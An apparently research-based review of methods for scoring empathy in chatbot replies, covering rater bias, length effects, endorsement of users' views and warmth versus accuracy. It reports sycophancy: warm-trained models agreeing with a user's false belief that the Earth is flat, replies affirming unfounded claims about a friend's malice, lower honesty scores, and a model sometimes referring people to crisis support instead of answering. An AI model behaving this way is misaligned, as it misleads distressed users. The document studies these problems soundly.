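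Pairwise choice has further drawbacks when a language model is the judge, though none of the evidence here is specific to empathy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that choices gave more reliable rankings than scores did, but that a reply gained 8.6 points just from being shown first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges picked winners between replies whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and often picked differently when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that long-windedness and assertiveness swayed choices more than they swayed scores. Teams should therefore run each pair in both orders and allow ties.

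Most studies should probably use choices to decide which chatbot is warmer and anchored scores to show how warm each one is.

### Labels and the halo effect

Whichever method a team uses, raters may be responding to more than the words. Ruben and colleagues tested this with their 1,454 participants, who rated replies from the study by Ayers and colleagues. Each reply had a label that named a chatbot or a physician as its author, and the label was false for about half of the participants. These are the mean ratings, from 1 to 5:

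| Rating | ChatGPT's reply, labelled "physician" | ChatGPT's reply, labelled "chatbot" | Physician's reply, labelled "physician" | Physician's reply, labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Liking | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| Overall goodness | 4.05 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 2.78 |

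The physician label raised empathy ratings by 0.35 points for ChatGPT's replies and 0.25 for the physicians'. Who actually wrote the reply mattered about three times as much as the label. Even with the chatbot label, ChatGPT's replies scored higher than physicians' replies with the physician label.

ChatGPT's lead on empathy is about one point in this table, and 0.65 points when Ruben and colleagues compared the two replies to each question directly. Both figures are well below the 1.5 points that Ayers and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the clinicians in the Ayers study saw the two replies together, and a curt reply looks worse beside a long, polite one.

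The size of the label effect is less certain than the random assignment suggests. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed checks, including one that asked them to recall the label. That left 978 people who had seen the physician label but only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the groups began at equal size, the checks removed about 62% of the chatbot-label group and 21% of the physician-label group. The people who remained may have had atypical views of chatbots.

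All five ratings rose and fell together. This could be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. The label results are evidence for this, since changing one word about the author raised ratings of the information's quality even though the information was the same.

Raters can also have good reason to let the label affect their scores. It is reasonable to trust medical advice more when a physician gives it, and "I'm worried about you" means more from someone who can worry. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, the advantage of a human label came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. If the label had only created a halo effect, it would presumably have raised ratings for other kinds of reply just as much.

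Quality and empathy may also be correlated in the replies themselves. A physician who writes only 15 words has little room for either. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the correlation between the two scores was 0.59 for physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. Physicians' effort probably varied more, which would produce this pattern. But ChatGPT's quality scores were also bunched near the top, and a restricted range lowers correlations.

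The clinicians could tell quality from empathy when the two differed. For a question about a head injury, they gave the physician's list of warning signs 4.67 for quality and 2.33 for empathy, while ChatGPT's reply got 4.33 and 4.67.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 mental health clinicians rated advice to newspaper readers without knowing who had written it. The AI advice scored 0.40 points higher than the experts' for emotional empathy and 0.25 higher for scientific quality. Only the empathy difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the clinicians judged empathy separately from scientific quality.

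Both explanations are probably partly right. A researcher could separate them by having one group rate empathy and another rate quality. If the two groups' scores still correlated, the correlation couldn't come from one person's overall impression. A researcher could also add a factual error to a warm reply and see whether its empathy score falls.

### Is it just length?

In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy, and they checked this by looking separately at longer physician replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of all comparisons, in 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter.

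ChatGPT still leads in this check, but the check is weak because most of the "long" physicians' replies were probably still much shorter than the ChatGPT replies they were compared with. The longest quarter of physicians' replies started at 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's had 168 or more.

Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, controlled length more directly. They took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. Six cancer specialists, in two teams of three, rated the replies from "very poor" (1) to "very good" (5):

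| Writer | Mean words | Mean empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

Claude's replies exceeded the length limit and scored highest, so their result is hard to interpret. The other two chatbots' replies were close in length to the physicians' and still scored 0.74 and 0.85 points higher, so length can't easily explain the whole difference.

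Reply length may explain some of GPT-3.5's lead over physicians. The lead was 1.5 points in the earlier study and half that in this one, where the replies were of similar length. The two studies also had different raters, questions and scale labels, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Two sets of replies can also have the same average length even when the paired replies differ in length. The confidence intervals in the study by Chen and colleagues imply that physicians' replies varied in length at least five times as much as those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A few very long answers could have raised the physicians' average while most of their replies were shorter than the chatbots'.

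Sadab and Sakhawat solved this problem by comparing two summaries only when they summarized the same sentence and used the same number of emojis. Across their eight models, the average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the differences in mean score. In the 2,599 matched comparisons, the model that had ranked sixth ranked first. Researchers could do the same with supportive replies by comparing only those whose lengths differ by no more than, say, ten words.

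*HEART* limited length by asking both people and models for one to three sentences, and raters still chose the models' messages more often. Together with the cancer study, this makes it likely that models' wording has some advantage apart from length, at least over the wording of people writing to strangers.

Whether to control for length depends on the question. A study of which chatbot will seem warmer to users should compare the replies as users would see them. The study should match lengths if the question is which chatbot is better at expressing empathy, because otherwise a developer could improve the score just by making the replies longer.

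### What observers' ratings can establish

A study could deal with all of this and still find that observers rate the AI replies higher. Mark Thornton argues in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2026) that such a result wouldn't show that AI is better at empathy than humans.

Thornton's argument starts from the "wisdom of the crowd". When many people independently guess an animal's weight, the average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses, because the errors cancel out. Language models learn from the writing of an enormous number of people, and Thornton thinks their replies benefit in a similar way, since combining so many examples removes the clumsiness of any one writer. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he says, "We are getting a synthesis of human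 empathy." A typical experiment then compares this synthesis with replies by individuals.

The analogy is helpful but inexact. Nobody can average two condolence messages the way they can average two weights, and the average message on the internet is not especially kind. Developers also train chatbots further on replies that people like, which is closer to selecting good replies than to averaging all replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* offers the simpler explanation that the models have learned a popular template and use it consistently. If so, people who learned the template should do about as well as the models, which researchers could test.

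In *HEART*, eight of the 16 models ranked above the best of three human replies, so poor human writing doesn't fully explain the models' advantage. But three people are too few to settle the matter. A fairer test would have a larger group write replies and combine them, then compare the combined reply with a model's.

The best answer to Thornton is that his explanation doesn't change the practical finding. An average guess is still the best one to use, wherever it came from, and a reply may comfort someone even if its wording derives from millions of other people. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues take this approach in an earlier article, *In praise of empathic AI*. They ask how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and propose that these expressions could improve human welfare.

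That defence needs evidence from recipients rather than observers' ratings. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people received replies and reported whether they felt heard. AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human ones, but when replies were accurately labelled as AI or human, people felt equally heard by both. This supports the claim that AI replies can help people feel understood, but not that they do so better than human replies when people know which they are getting.

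Thornton also compares empathic AI to a placebo, and argues that even clear benefits might not justify using it. Researchers can't settle that moral question by collecting ratings. The choices reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* suggest that people, too, care about more than the wording.

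## What one empathy score leaves out

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My best friend had a birthday dinner and didn't invite me. I found out from the photos. She did it to hurt me, and I've been crying all evening." Here are two possible replies:

> "Finding out from photos would sting, and of course you've been crying. She matters to you, and you weren't there."

> "Finding out from photos would sting, and of course you've been crying. She wanted to hurt you, and she did."

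Each reply has 20 words and would get a 4 on the scale for the bereavement message because it treats the crying as understandable. But in the reply that blames the friend, the chatbot also agrees that she acted out of malice, which it can't know. The dinner may have been for family, or someone else may have sent the invitations. A person who believes this reply could lose a friend over a misunderstanding.

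### Validating feelings and taking sides

Chi and colleagues studied this difference using 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, two for venting and two for advice. They had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, using a gate and four levels for each.

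Chi and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together. It sorted the nine behaviours into three groups:

- Soothing: validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth.
- Reframing: offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology and disputing a judgement of blame.
- Endorsing: agreeing about people's motives or how things will turn out, agreeing about blame and raising the emotional temperature.

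The correlation between soothing and endorsing was only 0.04, so a reply's soothing score barely predicts whether the reply takes the person's side. Soothing correlated at 0.31 with reframing. The rubric's separate definitions help keep the scores apart, but the soothing and endorsing scores would still have risen together if GPT-5.6 had usually done both in the same replies.

The rubric also scores cautious agreement lower than certainty. On the scale for agreeing about motives, "It really does look like they weren't prioritizing your needs there" scores 2, and "They clearly don't respect you" scores 3. "She wanted to hurt you, and she did" would score at least 3.

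These are the main results, with the effects of each role in standard deviations:

| Result | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies containing each behaviour | 80–93% | 68–85% | 19–40% |
| Friend role, compared with no role | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist role, compared with no role | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |
| Agreement between two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
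| Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Cases present that lay majorities caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Cases absent that lay majorities recognised as absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

Both the friend and therapist roles made GPT-5.6 more soothing, but it endorsed more as a friend and less as a therapist. A developer who measured only soothing would have counted both roles as improvements. As a friend, GPT-5.6 stated guesses about motives or outcomes as fact more often than it did as a therapist (by 13 percentage points) and agreed about blame more often (by 7 points), but its language was no more heated.

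Reply length doesn't explain the gap in endorsing between the friend and therapist roles, which grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations when Chi and colleagues adjusted for length. The gap in soothing was no longer reliable after that adjustment. Posts from the venting forums drew more endorsement than requests for advice, and the gap between the two roles was wider for them. People who are venting may therefore be the most likely to have a one-sided account confirmed.

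### Can raters see endorsement?

The two experts in the table came from a university's professional counselling programme and scored 60 of the replies. Their agreement on endorsing is low, and the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

For the lay ratings, 94 adults in the United States each read one post and its three replies without knowing that a language model had written the replies. About three people rated each reply. Their majority vote identified 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked (60%, as shown in the table, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%). Those 30 were presumably the clearer cases, since both experts had marked them.

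The last two rows of the table suggest that laypeople could tell whether soothing or endorsement was present about equally well, but were much readier to report soothing. Lay majorities reported soothing in 86% of the cases where it was present and 41% of those where it was absent, a gap of 45 points. For endorsement, the figures were 60% and 14%, a gap of 46 points. Clearer instructions about what counts as endorsement might therefore help. Lay raters also disagreed about how strong the endorsement was, with a very low ICC of 0.08.

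The same people rated how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. These did not differ significantly, and neither did ratings of how desirable the replies were. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in evaluations based on preference.

That is probably right, but the test is indirect. Nobody asked these raters for an empathy score, and the test compares roles rather than replies with and without endorsement. Many of the friend and therapist replies may have contained equally little endorsement. A more direct test would give raters pairs like the two replies about the birthday dinner, which differ only in their last sentence.

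Chi and colleagues also didn't measure effects on users, so their study doesn't show whether endorsement made anyone angrier or more distressed. They think it could, and compare it to co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly discuss a problem. These discussions can feel supportive while prolonging the distress.

A reply is sometimes right to endorse a user's view of who is to blame. If a man writes that his partner hit him, a reply that avoids saying who was at fault would be a poor one. Chi and colleagues accept that agreement about blame can support someone who has been treated unfairly. A team would therefore do better to flag each endorsement and have someone check whether the user's message supports the claim than to subtract marks every time.

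### The dispute over warmth and accuracy

A warm reply can also get its facts wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style, without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each model with its original version on questions with known answers.

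The warmer models made more errors on all four tests. The average increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The gap between warm and original models was 7.4 points overall, but 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. It was also wider when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Agreeing with a user's false belief is called sycophancy.

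Shi and colleagues dispute the explanation in their response to the preprint of this work, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They argue that further training on casual conversations can make a model worse at exam-style questions, whatever the tone of the replies, because the conversations are so unlike the tests.

To check, they trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. These are the losses in percentage points on three of the tests that both teams used:

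| Test | Model | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Llama | 9 | 9 |
| Common misconceptions | Qwen | 9 | 6 |
| Common misconceptions | DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |
| Trivia | Llama | 2 | 6 |
| Trivia | Qwen | 5 | 9 |
| Trivia | DeepSeek | 14 | 5 |
| Medical exam | Llama | 2 | 3 |
| Medical exam | Qwen | 3 | 4 |
| Medical exam | DeepSeek | 10 | 9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points after the original replies and 5.9 after the warm ones. Warmth therefore didn't increase the average loss on these tests, although it seems to have increased the loss for Llama and Qwen on trivia.

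For their own control, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of their larger models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. In these models, however, the training process alone didn't cause the damage to accuracy.

Comparing a warm model with its original shows what a developer would get from this kind of training, but not whether the tone or the training material was responsible. Comparing the original with a model trained on unaltered replies, as Shi and colleagues did, shows how much harm the material does by itself. Comparing warm and cold models trained on the same conversations comes closest to isolating style, but a concise style may suit factual questions, so part of the gap between them could be a benefit of coldness. Ibrahim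 and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, while the cold control used models with 32 billion or more, and larger models may forget less. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations. Training the same small and large models on original, cold and warm versions of one dataset would largely resolve the question.

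Another experiment by Shi and colleagues supports both sides. They wrote 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, all with warm replies. The losses on tests of trivia and common misconceptions nearly disappeared, as their explanation predicts. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek.

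When Shi and colleagues matched the tone to the task, using warm replies only for emotional support, all three models scored higher on MASK than their uniformly warm versions. This dataset had no neutral version, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, training a model to make every reply warm probably makes it somewhat less honest.

An empathy score doesn't show whether a reply is accurate. Shi and colleagues even instruct their GPT-4o judge not to confuse empathy with correctness. This is sensible, because a mixed score would be hard to interpret, but it means someone has to test accuracy separately.

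The accuracy test should include distressed messages, because emotional wording can change how accurately a model answers. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions, accuracy fell in five of six model versions. The untrained Llama dropped from 43% to 29% and sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering. However, emotional wording made all six versions more honest on the MASK benchmark.

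### How much empathy a message calls for

A five-point scale implies that more empathy is always better. If someone asks, "Should I negotiate my salary before or after signing the offer?", a reply that explores their unspoken fears could get a 5 even though the person would find it strange.

Wang and Juan (2026), in *Expecting Empathy*, looked at how people handle this on three Reddit forums for advice about careers, business and personal finance. They collected 28,239 posts with the top-ranked reply to each. A program sorted the posts by their wording into requests for a decision, expressions of emotion, and posts that contained both. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the empathy of each reply from 0 to 3 and estimated how much of it was practical:

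| Type of post | Mean empathy (0–3) | Replies with no empathy | Practical share of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 0.24 | 78% | 88% |
| Decision and emotion | 0.47 | 61% | 83% |
| Emotion only | 0.48 | 61% | 77% |

People who were upset about a decision got about as much empathy as people who were simply upset, but more practical content. Wang and Juan conclude that in such cases a chatbot should briefly acknowledge the difficulty and then give structured guidance. Such a reply might get only a 3 on a scale where higher marks require deeper responses.

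Empathy scores also varied by forum. Replies about stressful decisions averaged 0.57 on the careers forum and 0.24 on the personal finance forum, so a team's target would depend heavily on which forum it used as its standard.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Wang and Juan didn't check the model's scores against human ratings, and their second scoring method, which searched for set phrases, correlated only weakly with the first (0.23). Both methods found the same pattern across the three types of post, however. The figures also describe what strangers on advice forums do, which may not be what distressed people need. For example, six in ten of the top replies to purely emotional posts contained no empathy.

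Wang and Juan also suggest that good advice needs less empathy, because the most upvoted replies to stressful decisions had lower average empathy (0.37) than the least upvoted (0.50). The evidence is thin. The correlation between votes and empathy was −0.075, and after controlling for length, post type and forum, replies with more votes had slightly more empathy.

A simple way to allow for context is to also ask raters whether the reply showed too little empathy for the message, about the right amount or too much. Their answers would probably vary, but they would help identify replies such as a gushing response to a question about salaries, which would get a high main score.

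### What happens over a conversation

Suppose the person who missed the birthday dinner sends four more messages, and the chatbot starts every reply with "Of course you're hurt." Each reply could earn a 4, for an average of 4, even though the person might feel unheard by then. This is a realistic risk, since Zhan and colleagues found that older models repeated a tactic in the next turn about twice as often as people did.

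Raters who score replies one at a time can't see a chatbot's endorsement of the user's view grow over a conversation. A chatbot might say in its first reply that a friend "may have been thoughtless", and by its fifth be planning what to say to a friend who "obviously wants you gone". Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, so their figures don't measure how often this happens.

The user's next message also contains evidence about empathy that the reply alone doesn't. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) describe empathy in therapy as a sequence in which the client tries to explain something, the therapist offers an understanding of it, the client confirms or corrects this, and the therapist adjusts. In one of their examples, the therapist guesses wrongly about how a client criticises herself and misses the signs that she is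 about to disagree, which causes a small rupture between them.

A rater who saw only the therapist's guess might give it a 5. A team could rate how well a chatbot recovers when a user writes "No, that's not it," which might reveal more about its understanding than rating another hundred opening replies.

### Does a higher score mean more benefit?

The best evidence that empathy helps comes from studies of human therapists. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples totalling 6,138 clients. The correlation between a therapist's empathy and how well clients did was 0.28 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33), so empathy accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. That is substantial for a single feature of therapy, though results differed considerably between studies.

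A correlation can't show that empathy caused the improvement. Clients who are getting better may think more highly of their therapist, and motivated clients may be easier to understand. The ratings also describe relationships with human therapists, not single written replies.

The 2023 review by Elliott and colleagues looked at empathic reflections, which are closer to what a checklist measures. These are statements by a therapist meant to show an understanding of what the client has said. Across 43 samples, the review found virtually no relationship between therapists' use of these reflections and how the rest of the session went, the session's immediate results or the outcome of treatment.

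The two results are compatible because the 2018 review concerned the quality of a therapist's empathy, while the 2023 review counted reflections whether or not they were any good. The average in the later review may also be too low, because Elliott and colleagues entered a correlation of zero when all they knew about a result was that it wasn't significant. Much of the research was also on motivational interviewing for substance misuse, which aims to change a habit rather than to comfort. Even so, the finding gives reason to doubt that a chatbot helps users just because a gate shows that it acknowledges feelings in 95% of its replies.

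In the 2018 review, ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than measures of empathic accuracy did, which suggests that seeming to understand may matter more than being right. Psychologists were already arguing about what such ratings measure in the 1970s, when the dispute was over Charles Truax's "accurate empathy" scale, the nine-stage forerunner of Carkhuff's five levels.

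In a 1970 critique of the scale, Chinsky and Rappaport pointed out that raters gave therapists similar scores whether or not they could hear the client. Raters who couldn't hear the client could hardly be judging how accurately the therapist understood them, and may have been responding to the therapist's manner. Truax defended the scale in a 1972 reply. A rater needs to know what the client said to tell whether the therapist was right, although the therapist's words do contain clues. For example, "You're furious with your brother, and ashamed of it" makes it fairly clear what the client has been talking about.

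Researchers could easily repeat this test with chatbots by hiding the user's message from half the raters, or by pairing some replies with the wrong message. If "It makes sense that you feel hurt and let down" gets a 4 whether the user has lost a job, a friend or a parent, the raters are scoring writing style rather than understanding of the person.

Trials that vary only a chatbot's empathy would provide the most direct evidence of benefit. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, which compared three versions of a GPT-4o chatbot that coached people to be more physically active. One version was instructed not to be empathetic, one used the model's ordinary empathy, and one recognised openings for empathy and responded to them as health professionals do. Participants used each version in turn over six weeks.

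The average results hardly differed. After each conversation, participants reported their daily steps and how strongly they intended to follow the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Average daily steps | Intention to follow advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not empathetic | 4,741 | 4.36 |
| Ordinary empathy | 5,217 | 4.33 |
| Clinical empathy | 4,885 | 4.23 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in how empathetic participants found the three versions. But participants' intention to follow advice and their confidence in doing so improved faster over time with clinical empathy than with no empathy. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that empathy can influence people who don't notice it.

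That is possible, but only 13 of the 33 people who started were in the analysis, and the two favourable results were only just significant among many comparisons. The participants were also trying to walk more, not to cope with distress. The trial is therefore weak evidence either way about whether raising a chatbot's score from 3 to 4 would help someone who is grieving. A more informative trial would randomly assign distressed users to replies with different empathy scores, then ask about their mood and what they did over the following week.

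### The case for one score

Despite these limits, a single score is cheap to collect and raters understand it quickly. Extra questions often add less than their designers hope.

Kumar and colleagues call many of the Perceived Empathy questions redundant because the experts' answers to them overlapped so heavily. Answers to the three questions from Empathetic Dialogues also overlapped heavily, although those questions cover understanding, relevance and fluency, which are different qualities, since a fluent reply can be cold. Perhaps the experts answered all three from one general impression, similar to the halo effects in ratings of chatbots and physicians. Alternatively, supporters who wrote well may also have tended to be kind.

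The money saved by dropping redundant questions can pay for more raters. Averaging nine lay raters, for example, would raise the ICC for soothing from 0.29 to 0.79. A team that can afford nine ratings per reply would therefore get much more reliable scores from nine raters answering the same question than from one rater answering nine nearly identical questions.

This argument works only for questions that overlap. It doesn't apply to endorsement, which had a correlation with soothing close to zero. Nine people who rate only warmth will produce a very reliable score that still can't distinguish between the two replies about the birthday dinner.

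### Which extra scores are worth having

Chi and colleagues' results suggest that a team can combine validation, calming and affirming a person's worth in one empathy score without losing much, because the three rose and fell together. Separate marks for acknowledgement, concern and validation still help a developer see what to change in a chatbot's replies. They will probably add less to a comparison of two chatbots, particularly if both acknowledge and validate nearly every time.

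The most valuable measure to add to an empathy score is endorsement. It can start as a yes-or-no question about whether the reply states as fact a guess about someone's motives or about who is to blame. Trained raters, or an LLM judge that the team has checked against them, should answer it, because majorities of lay raters missed 40% of the cases that both experts had marked.

Reframing overlaps somewhat with soothing, so rating it adds less information, but it matters for a chatbot meant to help people see a situation differently. Like advice, it should have its own score and not count towards empathy, because a reply can be kind without offering a new perspective or a plan.

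Measuring accuracy requires a separate test with known answers, including questions from users who are upset or have the facts wrong. Measuring repetition requires whole conversations. Both can take less work than they seem to, because neither requires raters to make finer judgements about empathy.

A team considering another score can first try it on about 50 replies. If the new score nearly always rises and falls with the empathy score, it isn't worth collecting. If almost every reply gets the same mark, the score won't help rank chatbots, but it may still be worth keeping when the rare exception is serious, such as a reply that mocks someone for crying.
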